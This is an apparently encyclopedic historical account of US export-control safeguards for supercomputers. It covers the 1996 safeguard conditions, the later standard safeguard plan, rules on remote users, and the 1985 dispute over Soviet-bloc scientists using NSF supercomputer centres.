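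In development mode, a user could write, edit and test programs with a limited share of the computer's resources, but only after the staff had verified that the project matched the approved use. In production mode, the user had the full range of resources but could not change the program or run any tool capable of changing it. Before a program could move from development to production, the security staff and the exporter's representatives had to certify that it served an approved purpose.

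This made it hard for a user to run a large calculation with a program that nobody had examined. The safeguard worked only if the limit on development work was low, and the rule gives no figure. If a centre allowed one hour of processor time a day for testing, a user could accumulate 30 hours in a month without certification, provided the calculation could stop and restart from saved results. Staff could have noticed this only by comparing logs from many days.

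### A weather program from account request to production run

A hypothetical researcher at an Indian university wants to forecast monsoon rainfall on a supercomputer whose licence carries all the conditions. She first asks for an account, describes her project and estimates that she needs 40 hours of processor time a month. The peer review group examines her request and proposes limits for the project. Its meteorologist can judge whether a rainfall model needs that much time.

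The security staff and the Technical Consultative Committee then decide. They can refuse her because of her nationality, because the project falls outside the licence, or because her request for time is implausible. The licence also limits the centre's monthly processor time. If her project would take the centre over that limit, the committee needs written permission from Washington to approve it.

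A member of the security staff opens the user's account while one of the exporter's representatives watches. The user writes the program in development mode and tests it on a small area. The security staff can read the program and stop a test if the code or output does not look like weather forecasting.

When the program works, she submits it for certification. The security staff and the representative would expect to find equations for air, heat and moisture, and input files of weather observations. They can refuse to certify the program if it contains a large section with no apparent role in a forecast. After certification, protective software prevents unauthorised changes. If she later finds a mistake in how the program handles clouds, she must correct it in development mode and have the change approved.

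A user's first production run takes nine hours. The operating system records her name, the date, the time and how much of the machine she used. It also records how the program behaved, so that the staff can build a statistical profile of it. The staff inspect the log the next day. If a later run is still running after 30 hours, they can suspend it and examine the output. The peer review group must also list any run that exceeds her limits in a monthly report to the security staff.

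The consultant's quarterly audit and an annual inspection by American officials or the exporter come later still. The inspectors can compare archived logs with the licence and read saved programs and data. These checks may come months after a run, too late to stop it, but the researcher can lose her access and the exporter its licence because of what the inspectors find.

### What changed from the earlier supercomputer rules

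The 1996 conditions replaced those in section 776.11(f)(4) of the older regulations. The American computer specialist Seymour Goodman had described that section in *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a paper from a meeting in December 1992. He had one American and three Russian co-authors, one of them head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons centre. According to the paper, the section applied to computers of 195 MTOPS or more and already covered restricted nationals, passwords, the selection of programs, daily inspection of logs and records of how each program ran. The main elements of the 1996 list were therefore at least three years old.

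The draft regulations that Commerce published in May 1995, while section 776.11 was still in force, give more detail. They may not match that section exactly, because the Bureau of Export Administration had said in February 1994 that it intended to revise the safeguards for certain countries.

The longest list in the draft has 34 conditions, and the 1996 rule repeats them almost unchanged. In both versions, the condition on peer review mistakenly refers to paragraph 28 instead of paragraph 30 for the two bodies that approve users. Commerce probably copied the list from an older version with different numbering.

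The 1996 rule added two conditions. One gave the exporter electronic access from outside the centre, so that its staff could inspect logs and work in progress. The other required the exporter to supply people for a specified period to help manage, operate and safeguard the machine.

The larger changes concerned who had to accept the conditions. The 1995 draft in the Federal Register still graded buyers by country, as Commerce had done since 1992, and it specified what each group had to accept:

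- Ten allies faced three minimum conditions: secure shipment, no resale or transfer without permission, and no access for restricted nationals.
- Nine other countries had to have a "Level 1" plan with nine safeguards, such as passwords and "appropriate monitoring".
- A third group, including Egypt, Poland and Taiwan, had to have a "Level 2" plan, for which officials selected from the 34 conditions.

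In 1996 the bureau replaced these grades with a single list for all licences. By then the ten allies were in Tier 1 and needed no licence.

The 1996 rule also narrowed the definition of a restricted national. The draft had included citizens of countries under national security controls, such as Russia and China, unless they had settled permanently in the United States, Japan or one of the ten allies. The 1996 definition included only citizens of the seven Tier 4 countries. A Russian scientist could now apply to use an American computer in Brazil without special permission from Washington, although the United States had originally devised the safeguards to keep Soviet scientists off such machines.

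### The standard plan of the 2000s

The Bureau of Industry and Security later used a much shorter standard plan for most buyers in Tier 3. In the version that followed the change of performance measure in April 2006, the buyer promised not to use the computer for:

- national security work that the exporting country's government had not authorised;
- nuclear explosive devices;
- complete rockets or unmanned aircraft capable of delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
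- nuclear fuel or heavy water plants in countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty;
- facilities for producing chemical or biological weapons.

The plan's definition of a delivery system includes space launch vehicles and sounding rockets, which scientists use to study the upper atmosphere, only if they are intended to deliver such weapons. A civilian space agency could therefore have argued that the ban did not cover its launcher.

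The table compares the full list of 1996 with the text of the standard plan.

| Duty | 1996 list | Standard plan of the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter's staff at the centre | Guide the security staff and attend key tasks | No such duty |
| Accounts and passwords | Security staff manage them with the exporter's representatives present | Security staff supervise them alone |
| Development and production modes | Separate modes, with certification between them | No such duty |
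| Program inspection | Before production, and at other times if necessary | As necessary; staff remove programs that break the conditions |
| Usage logs | Staff inspect them daily and keep them for at least one year | Staff inspect them "to the extent necessary" and keep them for at least two years |
| Random samples of data | Security staff take them | No such duty |
| Statistical profiles of programs | The system records data for every production run | No such duty |
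| Operating system source code | Only the exporter's representatives have access | No such duty, though software must protect the system |
| Maintenance and spare parts | The exporter does all repairs and controls the parts | No such duty |
| Monthly reports | Security staff and the exporter's representatives write them | No such duty |
| Quarterly independent audit | The buyer pays for it | No such duty |
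| Committees and peer review | They approve users and projects | No such duty |
| Monthly limit on processor time | The licence sets it, and Washington must approve any excess | The centre's software limits use, but the plan sets no figure |
| Restricted nationals | No access without permission, and no work on their behalf | No access without permission |
| American inspection of the centre | At least once a year, on short notice | On short notice, with no set frequency |

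The table overstates the change for some buyers. Officials had always selected from the 1996 list, so an ordinary customer might never have faced a quarterly audit, and they could also add conditions to the standard plan. But the standard plan required less by default. Most of the duties missing from it had given outsiders a regular role in the centre: the exporter's representatives, the independent consultant and the mixed technical committee. Under the standard plan, the buyer's staff supervised themselves except when an inspector visited.

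The Bureau of Industry and Security also defined computational access in its sample plan as the ability to create, load or execute a program. In the 1995 draft, the term had covered even retrieving a file. The narrower definition excluded a bank clerk who entered transactions into an approved program, which made the plan easier for businesses to follow. It also excluded a person who only retrieved the results of someone else's calculation.

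The requirement for a safeguard plan has outlasted the Computer Tiers. In August 2026, a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces American trade rules, still had a paragraph headed "Security Safeguard Plan requirement".

### Preventing misuse and detecting it

Goodman, Levin and colleagues distinguish "hard" controls, such as passwords, locked rooms and the certification of programs, which make misuse difficult, from "soft" controls, such as logs, audits and statistical profiles, which reveal it afterwards. Some conditions served as both, since a guard who noticed an odd program could suspend it before it finished.

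The paper also suggests a less obvious hard control, which is to supply a computer with too little storage, immature programming tools or poor software for displaying results. Such a machine would do less useful work than its rated speed implied. The exporter could remove these limits as the buyer earned trust, which would give the buyer a continuing reason to behave well. An ordinary licence offered a weaker incentive once the whole computer had arrived.

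One proposal was for Western governments to relax the controls on Russian computer centres in stages, removing hard controls first and keeping soft ones longer to verify that nobody was misusing the machines. At first, Western managers would collect usage data at the centre. Later, the computer could send the data automatically to monitors elsewhere, for example by satellite.

The standard plan of the 2000s did not follow that sequence. It dropped the hard control of certification, but also the statistical profiles, data sampling and quarterly audits that would have helped show whether buyers were behaving well without it. It kept passwords, physical security, logs and the possibility of an American inspection. It also lengthened the period for keeping logs, which helped only if someone read them.

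### What a usage log could reveal

Goodman, Levin and colleagues thought that logs gave a useful general idea of how people were using a computer. A log could record who ran which program, for how long and with what demands on the machine. But they warned that this information was not enough to identify the larger problem the program was solving. They also noted that applications were hard to tell apart while running.

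Some kinds of misuse would still have stood out. If the weather researcher lent her password to a colleague, the log might record work on a day when she was abroad. If she managed to run a different program under her usual program's name, the statistical profile would probably change. A program that normally took nine hours but ran for 30 would also prompt questions.

A general-purpose program would have been harder to police. The paper lists both weather prediction and the modelling of airflow around vehicles among fields with indirect military relevance. Suppose the researcher obtains certification for a program that calculates airflow over hills, and later enters the shape of a missile as input. She has not modified the program, so the protection against changes does not stop her. If the new calculation has the same number of points and steps, it will use about the same processor time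 and memory, and the log will record a normal run.

The evidence would be in the input and output files. The random samples of data in the 1996 list were therefore a better defence than the log, but the rule does not say how much data the staff should sample. If they examined the files from 1% of runs, a single forbidden run would have a 1% chance of selection. A user who made 100 forbidden runs would face a much higher risk that the staff examined at least one of them:

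1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

That assumes the examiner always recognises the problem. If the examiner does so only half the time, the chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. Larger samples will not help if nobody at the centre can tell that a file of coordinates describes a missile.

The safeguards therefore depended heavily on the expertise of the people applying them. Security guards and the exporter's engineers might understand the computer but not the physics. A university's peer review group was more likely to understand both, but its members were reviewing their colleagues. Goodman, Levin and colleagues proposed joint projects in which Russian and Western scientists worked on the same problems and helped to supervise the centre. A Western meteorologist who used the program every week would have had a good chance of noticing a strange calculation. Joint projects could have worked at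 a few research centres, but they would not have suited a company with commercial secrets.

The standard plan of the 2000s did not include sampling, profiles or peer review. Between inspections, it relied on the buyer's staff to read logs and check programs when they thought it necessary. American inspectors could still analyse any program run on the machine, but if a log contained only normal runs, they could not use it to decide which program or data to examine first.

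### The cost to exporters and buyers

In the 1996 rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration estimated that the paperwork would take an average of five minutes for each usage or authorisation log and 30 minutes for each monthly report. A centre that completed one log a day and one report a month would spend about 36 hours a year on them.

These figures leave out the more expensive duties. The rule required round-the-clock security supervision. If the buyer used guards, staffing a single post for 168 hours a week would take at least four full-time employees. The buyer also paid for four audits a year. The exporter had to provide representatives and do all the maintenance, though the rule did not prevent it from including those costs in its price. Researchers lost time whenever they had to wait for someone to certify a program.

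Negotiations over safeguards could lose a manufacturer the sale. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993), a newspaper report, describes a $10 million supercomputer that Cray Research built for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials spent two years arguing about how to keep the machine from being used for nuclear weapons and missiles, and India withdrew in December 1992. Cray could not find another buyer because the design was by then 11 years old, so it used the machine to test replacement parts.

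The Indian government had meanwhile spent $10 million developing its own supercomputers, which it could use without American conditions. Lisa Kjaer, Cray's director of international trade affairs, told Auerbach that the company's product was better, but not by enough to overcome India's anger at giving up control over how it used the computer, though Cray had an interest in blaming the safeguards. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a Washington research group, thought the policy had succeeded because it had forced India to build its own machine.

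## Remote users and network connections

Guards and locked doors could not stop a scientist at a distant terminal from running programs on a supercomputer. In the early 1990s the United States largely avoided this problem by keeping exported supercomputers off networks. By 2004 it was asking exporters to declare every remote site, and many of those sites had to sign their own undertakings.

### The isolated computer of the early 1990s

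In their paper for the December 1992 meeting, Goodman, Levin and colleagues list "complete lack of connection to networks or remote terminals" among the hard controls in the Supercomputer Safeguards Plan. By this description, users had to travel to the machine, where staff could see who was using it.

The word "complete" may be slightly too strong. The lists of conditions that Commerce published in 1995 and 1996 allowed outside connections with the U.S. government's permission. If the older rules contained the same exception, the ban was a strong default that the government could waive.

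The effect of isolating a supercomputer from outside networks depended on the country. According to the paper, Russian facilities for interactive remote use of fast computers were extremely limited at best, and e-mail became generally available there only in the 1990s. A Russian centre would therefore have lost little at first. In the West, high-speed networks had already changed how researchers used these machines and worked together, so a university with an isolated supercomputer could share it only with scientists willing to travel.

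Goodman, Levin and colleagues also considered remote access itself as a safeguard. They thought the arrangement least open to misuse was a government-run centre in the United States or another NATO country, which foreigners could use in person or over a network connection. Foreign engineers would have little chance to copy the hardware, and there would be almost no risk of diversion during an international conflict, presumably because the host could cut off the users. But staff could not easily tell applications apart while they ran, so a user could still run a forbidden calculation.

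### The 1996 conditions on networks and terminals

The Bureau of Export Administration's January 1996 rule set conditions for connecting an exported computer to outside systems. These conditions, too, applied only if officials chose to impose them.

The buyer needed prior authorisation to network the computer with any computer outside the centre, but not to link computers inside it. An outside link could let outsiders use the computer, and it could also let the buyer divide one large problem among several machines. The bureau noted in the same rule that software for doing this was improving rapidly. The requirement gave officials some control over such combinations, which the CTP formula did not count if only a local area network joined the machines.

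Remote terminals, even in a neighbouring building, generally needed Washington's permission too. Approved terminals needed physical security equivalent to the centre's. A terminal on a professor's desk would not have qualified, because the centre was supervised around the clock. The rule does not define "equivalent", so officials might have accepted a locked room with an alarm. If they insisted on a permanent guard at each terminal room, a university with terminals in three departments would have needed at least twelve more full-time employees. Securing terminals was already a point of dispute with American universities in 1985.

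The terminals could use only "minimal" amounts of processor time, memory and other resources. The rule gives no figure, but a low limit would have ruled out serious calculations. Suppose a terminal could use 1% of the computer's capacity. A weather forecast that took the whole machine nine hours would take 900 hours from the terminal, or more than 37 days, too late to be useful. A remote user could have written and tested the program but would have had to go to the centre for the full run. However, the limit applied to terminals, not users, so a buyer might have argued that it did not cover a job that a user submitted remotely and the centre's staff started later.

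Before a remote user could reach the computer, the security staff, guided by the exporter's representatives, had to validate both the password and the user's identity, so an automatic password check was not enough. The rule gives no method for identifying someone in another building. A guard at the terminal room could have checked the person's documents and telephoned the centre, in which case the requirement for equal physical security would have helped verify identity as well as prevent theft.

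Each terminal also had to connect to the computer through a dedicated access line and a network access controller, which regulated incoming connections. The dedicated line would let the centre know which room a session came from, whereas on a shared network someone with a stolen password might have connected from almost anywhere.

Finally, data from outside the centre had to pass through the access controller or a separate processor before it entered the supercomputer, so that staff could check it for problems such as an unapproved program or an input file unrelated to the user's project. Terminals in the same compound as the centre were exempt, perhaps because staff could supervise them more easily. The rule did not say how much data staff had to examine, and it covered only incoming data. To check the results sent back to a remote user, staff had to rely on their general power to inspect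 output.

Examining the data became harder as connections got faster. At 64,000 bits a second, a gigabyte takes almost 35 hours to arrive, which gives staff some time to look at the data as it comes in. At 10 million bits a second, it takes about 13 minutes.

Together, these conditions made an approved terminal room in effect part of the computer centre. They suited a university with one or two outlying laboratories but would have been very hard to apply to a network with hundreds of users.

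A separate condition prohibited "conscious or direct ties" to networks operated by restricted nationals, or to the subscribers of those networks. The words "conscious or direct" were probably necessary because a centre allowed to join a national research network might be linked through it to many foreign networks, and its staff could not have traced every indirect connection.

The American government could require the exporter to have an electronic link to the computer, which was used for both repairs and inspection. Through the link, the company could collect statistical profiles of production runs, logs of development and production work, and reports of security incidents. The link could supplement or replace the exporter's staff at the centre, and replacing them would have saved the company money at a distant site.

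The remote maintenance connection was a risk because an intruder who controlled it could have reached the logs and the operating system. The bureau therefore treated the maintenance equipment as part of the operating system. Only the exporter's operational staff or its representatives could use it, and the equipment and its communication links needed protection against tampering.

### Four tests of "computational access"

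The Bureau of Industry and Security's standard safeguard plan of the 2000s was simpler. The buyer could not allow "remote computational access" without the bureau's authorisation. An authorised buyer had to take "appropriate steps" to protect the system and keep audit trails of all users. The plan did not mention dedicated lines, guarded terminal rooms or a separate processor for incoming data.

The plan defined computational access as creating, loading or executing a program, including any system administration, but not retrieving stored data or exchanging transactional data with an approved program. It also contained no general ban on networks, so an office that only looked up records could connect to the computer without seeking U.S. government approval.

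| Remote user | Computational access? | Able to write or change programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank clerk who enters transactions | No: the plan excludes this expressly | No |
| Engineer who runs a fixed application | Yes: the engineer executes a program | No, if the application is truly fixed |
| Student who compiles code | Yes: the student creates a program | Yes |
| System administrator | Yes: the plan includes this expressly | Almost certainly |

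The bank clerk needs an express exclusion because each deposit she enters makes the computer run part of a program. But she does not choose the program and can use it only for banking.

The engineer is the hardest case. He uses an application that calculates the stresses in a structure, and he supplies only the shape, the material and the loads. He could argue that, like the clerk, he is only sending data to an approved program. But the plan refers to "transactional" data and gives banking as its example, and a stress calculation is not a transaction in any ordinary sense. He could also enter the dimensions of a missile casing instead of a bridge, which is a practical reason to treat him differently from the clerk. The bureau's 2004 guidance supports treating him differently, since it distinguishes full from limited computational access and describes users who can run only certain applications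 as having limited access. Some engineering packages also let users add their own routines, and an engineer who could do that would have had something close to full access.

A student who compiles code creates a program, even if somebody else runs it, because compiling translates what a person has written into a form the computer can run. A system administrator might never perform a calculation, but he can install software, open accounts and perhaps alter the logs used to identify other users. The buyer also needed permission for an outside contractor to administer the computer over a network.

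The definition also determined which records American officials could expect to see. The plan's two-year record-keeping requirement covered only computational access and security incidents, so it applied to a log of the student's sessions but not to the clerk's ordinary transactions.

The standard plan's definition of access did not cover one kind of remote use. A foreign scientist could send a program to a colleague at the centre, who ran it and made the results available for the scientist to retrieve. Only the colleague had computational access. If the scientist was a restricted national, the 1996 list would have prohibited this, because it banned work on such a person's behalf. The standard plan had no such ban. The buyer still had to keep to the approved uses, but the definition of access did not prevent the arrangement if the program was for ordinary research.

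### The exception for commercial buyers

Commercial buyers faced a narrower ban on restricted nationals under both the 1996 rule and the standard plan. They needed permission only to let such people write or change programs, which was called "user-accessible programmability". A bank in India could let a Syrian employee enter transactions or run a fixed reporting program, but it needed permission before he could write his own programs.

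The exception applied only to computers used solely for the six kinds of business the bureau had listed, such as banking, insurance and reservations. It would not have covered the computer used by the engineer in the table, because his stress calculations were technical work. His employer therefore needed permission if he was a restricted national.

Most businesses on the list depended on remote users. An airline reservation system needs terminals in other places, and a point-of-sale system needs a connection to every shop. If the 1996 conditions on terminals had applied in full, each till would have needed security equivalent to the computer centre's. The Bureau of Export Administration did not say which conditions its reduced safeguards for such buyers would drop, but those on remote terminals were presumably among them.

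The 1996 exception was also awkwardly drafted. It appeared in the clause on access, while separate clauses barred restricted nationals from receiving passwords or user IDs and barred anyone from doing work on the computer on their behalf. Under a literal reading, the Indian bank could let its Syrian clerk use the system but could not give him an ID, and processing an Iranian customer's account might even have counted as work on a restricted national's behalf. The bureau probably did not intend either result. It had said that commercial buyers were prohibited "only" from giving programmability, and it could leave the other clauses out of a licence. The standard plan fixed the problem by keeping the access ban and the exception but omitting the other clauses.

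Some access restrictions also applied to computers that exporters could ship without applying for an individual licence. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002) bars nationals of seven countries from access "either physically or computationally" to computers shipped under one such licence exception. A buyer under the exception would not normally have signed a safeguard plan, so it might not have known about the ban unless the exporter explained it.

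### Declaring remote sites

In its 2004 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters that every application must state whether the computer would have remote end users. If so, the exporter had to give their location and say whether they would have full or limited computational access. Before applying, the exporter therefore had to ask how the customer planned to share the computer, which a university might not yet have decided.

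The number of signatures depended on what the remote users could do. If they had full access and were not limited to a specific application, the bureau might require an addendum to the safeguard plan for each site. In most cases someone at the site, or someone responsible for it, had to sign. If the users belonged to a large corporation and could run only certain applications, such as business or financial software, one plan was enough, and an official of the parent company or the system administrator could sign it for everyone.

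The safeguards depended on what remote users could do with the computer rather than on how many sites they worked from. If a university in a Tier 3 country bought a computer and let physicists at two other institutes compile and run their own code, the university signed the main plan and each institute might have to sign an addendum. A retailer with forty branches that all used the same accounting program signed only one plan.

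The guidance is less clear about other combinations. An independent engineering firm that used one fixed application on the university's computer would have had only limited access, but it would not have been part of a large corporation. A multinational company whose engineers wrote their own programs at five sites would probably have needed addenda, since the concession for corporations covered only limited access. In such cases the exporter had to ask the bureau or risk a delay late in the review, when the agencies could still add requirements because of remote users.

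In the standard plan's closing certification, the buyer and, where applicable, "all the remote access end-users" agreed not to use the computer for the prohibited activities. A remote institute therefore could not claim that only the computer's owner had accepted the restrictions.

A 2009 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance used weighted teraflops in place of MTOPS but repeated the rules on remote users word for word. Those rules still depended on where the users were and what kind of access they had.

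### Why officials came to rely on identifying users

Remote computational access still needed permission in the 2000s, so the rules had changed less than a comparison of the early ban with the 2004 guidance suggests. After getting permission, the buyer had to declare the users, obtain signatures and keep audit trails, whereas the 1996 list had called for secure rooms and dedicated lines. The standard plan no longer required permission for connections that did not involve computational access.

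The two approaches also overlapped. Officials could still have chosen the conditions on terminals for a particularly sensitive sale until April 2006, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) removed the long list of safeguards from the regulations. The rule's stated reason was that a sample plan was available on the bureau's website. It presents the deletion as organisational and gives no reason for preferring signatures and audit trails to controls on the connection itself.

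The earlier documents do not give that reason either. In the 1996 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration cited the "ready availability of high-speed communications links", but it did so to explain why fast computing was becoming widespread and the performance limits had to rise. The proposal by Goodman, Levin and colleagues to relax hard controls initially concerned Russia, and the 2004 guidance does not mention the proposal.

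The most likely explanation is that networks had become a normal part of computing. An isolated machine would have been a poor purchase for a university that worked with other institutions or a company with offices in several countries. Extending the 1996 terminal safeguards to many sites would also have been expensive, and faster lines made incoming data harder to examine. Officials who wanted to keep approving such sales needed conditions that buyers could meet.

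The shift of concern from Soviet scientists to weapons programmes in the buyer's own country may have contributed, because keeping a computer off networks did not stop staff on site from using it. With a list of remote sites, officials could at least see which other institutes would share the computer and compare those names with what they knew about weapons programmes. This is consistent with the closer scrutiny that universities and military users with remote sites faced in 2004.

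In February 1994, the Bureau of Export Administration released buyers of some older machines from their conditions, including restrictions on network connections. Its rule made many computers of up to 500 or 1,000 MTOPS, depending on the country, eligible for a general licence. A buyer in an eligible country could then connect a 400-MTOPS computer that it had promised to keep off networks, although officials had not decided that the computer's remote users were harmless.

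The later safeguards gave less assurance about who was using an account. An audit trail could show that an account at a particular institute had run a program at a certain time, but not whether the user was the account's owner or a colleague with the password, which the guard at a terminal room in 1996 could have checked. Under the later plan, the computer centre had to trust the remote institute to control its own users, and American officials could hold the institute responsible because it had signed the plan.

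That signature gave officials limited leverage over an institute that had bought nothing from the United States. They could press the computer's owner to disconnect the institute, and could take the breach into account if the institute later applied for a computer of its own. Their main leverage was over the owner, through the hardware licence. American law has kept this emphasis on hardware. When the House voted in January 2026 to let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate remote access, the bureau did not treat cloud computing services as exports, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

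## Foreign users of supercomputers inside the United States

The 1984 agreement with Japan kept scientists from Communist countries off exported supercomputers, but no rule kept them off those in the United States. In the summer of 1985, an Eastern European scientist was studying comets on a Cray at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, according to Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses* (1985). If that scientist came from the Soviet bloc, a Swedish centre with a newly exported Cray would have had to refuse the same work. American negotiators had told Japan that they planned to address this gap soon, but when they tried, universities and parts of their own government resisted.

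### Computers that the government owned

An interagency working group spent several months looking for domestic rules that would be the "functional equivalent" of the export conditions. According to US State Department papers for a meeting on 12 August 1985, the United States had 65 American-made supercomputers outside the Defense Department, of which 29 were at government installations, 30 were privately owned and six were at universities. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that pays for academic research, was about to fund four more centres, at Princeton, Cornell, the University of Illinois and the University of California, San Diego.

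Officials started with the government's own computers. A draft policy from May 1985 would have prohibited "non-resident aliens" of proscribed countries from using them. Computer centres would have denied these people passwords and user IDs, monitored everyone's use of the machines, and avoided "conscious or direct ties" to the networks of proscribed countries. The 1996 conditions for exported computers used the same phrase, so the domestic and export rules probably shared a common text, though it is unclear which used the phrase first.

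At the August meeting, every agency except the Energy Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy supported a strict ban for these machines. Those two said that nobody had briefed them on the threat and that the facts behind the restriction were not well developed. Someone pointed out that the Energy Department had helped negotiate the agreement with Japan. But the department ran weapons laboratories, so it was well placed to judge how much weapons work a visitor could do on a borrowed machine. The National Security Agency offered to brief both offices, and officials from both were about to visit the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Under Secretary of State William Schneider, who chaired the meeting, agreed to postpone the decision until they returned.

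### Three options for universities and companies

The working group wanted to treat the NSF centres like private computers, so that universities would not have to run two systems of control. It proposed three ways to deal with proscribed nationals at these sites.

| Option | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| No access, enforced at first through visas | Matches Japan's practice and the export conditions; gives the most protection; leaves enforcement to the government; affects few people | Stops harmless research; may provoke new restrictions on American scientists in Communist countries; needs more monitoring by the FBI and immigration officers, and may still fail |
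| No access, with exceptions that the government approves case by case | Allows some work that universities value | Creates reviews that strain the government and annoy applicants; leaves centres with much of the paperwork of indirect access; weakens the export conditions |
| Indirect access, with centre managers screening programs and monitoring the work | Lets basic research continue; gives centres a better knowledge of what programs do; may be more acceptable to universities | Needs a complicated bureaucracy; makes misuse more likely; puts the burden on centre managers; is hard to enforce for remote users |

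The papers also opposed indirect access on diplomatic grounds. They argued that Washington could not go on imposing full restrictions on foreign buyers if Soviet scientists could readily get such access in the United States. A Swedish university could have asked why it was less able than Cornell to screen a program. This was a good reason to apply the same rule in both places, but not necessarily the stricter one. Washington could also have allowed screened access at foreign centres, though that would have meant reopening its agreement with Japan.

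Under a visa ban, university staff would not have to judge anyone's research, but the ban could not easily reach a person who bought computer time from a company. The papers listed two private machines whose owners leased time to any customer. Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers* (1985) describes another supplier, the Hollywood firm Digital Productions, which leased out its Cray when it was not using it for film and advertising graphics. Pamela Smith, an aide to Schneider, told the magazine that it "just wouldn't make sense" to control campus machines but not commercial ones.

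Stephen Bryen, the Defense Department official in charge of technology controls, firmly opposed exceptions, saying he had "serious doubts that we are capable of administering exceptions in any meaningful way". John Connolly, the NSF's director of advanced scientific computing, wanted them for Chinese scholars, for example, because the Reagan administration already treated China differently from the Soviet bloc in other matters.

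The group did not choose a final policy at its August meeting. It agreed to send a team to consult several universities, with "no access" as the opening proposal, and to return to the question in September. It also left the treatment of Chinese scientists to these consultations.

### The problem of remote terminals

Whatever option it chose, the working group also wanted centres outside government to adopt some basic safeguards voluntarily. These included passwords, separate categories of access, and physical security for the computer, its software and every terminal, including remote ones.

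The NSF accepted all of this except securing remote terminals, which it called impracticable because there were so many. It was building the centres to serve thousands of researchers across the country, and some already used supercomputers through national networks such as ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet.

The NSF proposed stronger security in the "front-end" computers, the smaller machines that handled users' connections and passed their work to the supercomputer. A centre could then check all users at one point, but it still would not know who was using a valid password at a distant terminal. Participants at the meeting accepted the other safeguards but asked the working group to reconsider terminals. Eleven years later the Commerce Department still listed physical security for remote terminals among its possible conditions for foreign buyers, although the NSF had considered it unworkable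 in the United States.

### The universities refuse to sign

The universities had already objected. The NSF's draft contracts for the four centres included a clause that barred citizens of Warsaw Pact countries and China, and university officials refused to sign when they saw it in June 1985. Allen Sinisgalli, who negotiated for the universities behind the Princeton centre, told Physics Today that the government was trying for the first time to control a facility that did no classified work.

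The foundation then asked the universities instead to promise to follow whatever national policy the government eventually adopted. San Diego agreed, and so did the Princeton group, which kept the right to withdraw if the policy infringed academic freedom. Illinois and Cornell objected to this too, and the magazine's September report says that the NSF dropped the new wording for them. Its December report says instead that every contract included a reminder of the future policy. Sanger wrote in July that San Diego, through the private company that would run the centre, had accepted wording suggested by the Defense Department. In all these accounts, the original ban was abandoned at Princeton, Cornell and Illinois.

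Universities objected above all to policing their own scholars. *Curb on Campus Computers* (Sanger, 1985) describes a 1982 precedent in which the State Department wanted Stanford University to enforce restrictions on Nikolay Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert. Stanford cancelled the visit, saying that the government could not let him into the country and then expect the university to follow him around. Thomas Rogers of Cornell said that in the worst case his university might have to leave the supercomputer project.

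On 3 November 1985, the council of the American Physical Society accepted that the government could classify information essential to national defence, but called restrictions on unclassified university facilities "an unprecedented intrusion into institutional academic freedom". It argued that a university must be free to choose its researchers on academic grounds, whatever the size of the threat.

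### How serious was the threat?

Other critics doubted that the danger was real. Michael Levine, a physicist at Carnegie-Mellon University, called it "laughable" that any university would give unknown people unrestricted access for unknown purposes. Academics told Sanger that Soviet scientists would not risk revealing a secret military project by running it on an American machine, and could not get enough computer time for a large project. Arthur Kusinski, a lawyer at the NSF, made a similar point about computer time but conceded that foreigners with unlimited access could do harm.

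Connolly tried to measure the problem by checking the names of 700 principal investigators, the scientists who led NSF projects, against State Department records. He found two people whom the policy might exclude, both Czech citizens. He called this "at most" a 1% problem, and two in 700 is about 0.3%. But he did not check the students and visiting researchers who worked under these project leaders, and Bryen's warnings were largely about visitors.

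The Defense Department's case extended beyond secret weapons calculations. Its officials said Soviet scientists had asked American colleagues for supercomputer time to model the atmospheric disaster that might follow a nuclear war. Donald Goldstein, who worked on trade security at the Pentagon, saw an "obvious spillover" from such a study to the effects of a nuclear explosion on an American target. A log of users and programs would not have settled this case, because the program's purpose was already known and the dispute was over whether it was harmless.

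Intelligence officials also feared that visitors would gain experience on American supercomputers that they could not get at home. Physics Today reports that this worried the officials even more than code-breaking or weapons work during a visit. A scientist could learn to write efficient programs for a supercomputer while doing only approved research, so screening would not prevent this. The same reasoning could have justified excluding Soviet scientists from many other laboratories. Critics had this in mind when they asked which scientific instruments would be restricted next.

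### The foundation's alternative

On 27 September 1985 the NSF's director, Erich Bloch, sent Schneider a letter proposing safeguards that he hoped would make a ban unnecessary. The centres would keep the computers in locked rooms with staff watching them around the clock. They would make user manuals freely available, but only the computer contractors would hold the maintenance manuals. The NSF would receive lists of all users and make them available to intelligence agencies.

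The plan relied mainly on scientific review. Most computer time would go to research that other scientists judged worth doing, with small blocks for teaching and industrial users. The centres would measure each person's use by the millisecond and report it to the project's leader. A researcher who used more time than the published results could explain would attract attention, and Bloch expected American colleagues to be especially alert if that researcher came from the Soviet bloc. He also wanted to let Soviet-bloc students do short calculations for their courses under supervision.

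Bloch acknowledged that abuse by an authorised user was a bigger worry than a break-in. His safeguards were suited to detecting large amounts of unexplained computing, but were less effective against someone who did useful civilian research and ran a small military calculation within the same allocation. The plan also called for colleagues to watch one another. This was close to the policing that universities had refused to do, although the plan did not require universities to exclude anyone because of citizenship.

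### An uncertain outcome

In February 1986 the Los Angeles Times editorial *Big Brother Wins Another* said that the government had "apparently won" strict limits on Soviet-bloc scholars at the NSF centres, which by then numbered five. It urged universities to reject the rules, arguing that if a particular scholar was dangerous, the government should refuse a visa rather than admit the person and make a university keep watch.

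Officials continued to disagree about the ban. By May 1986 Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had publicly questioned the need for a ban without exceptions. Robert Park of the American Physical Society cited Hicks's remarks in a reply to a critic in *Supercomputer access* (Physics Today, 1986). It is uncertain whether the universities ever operated under a strict ban or, if they did, what exceptions they could use.

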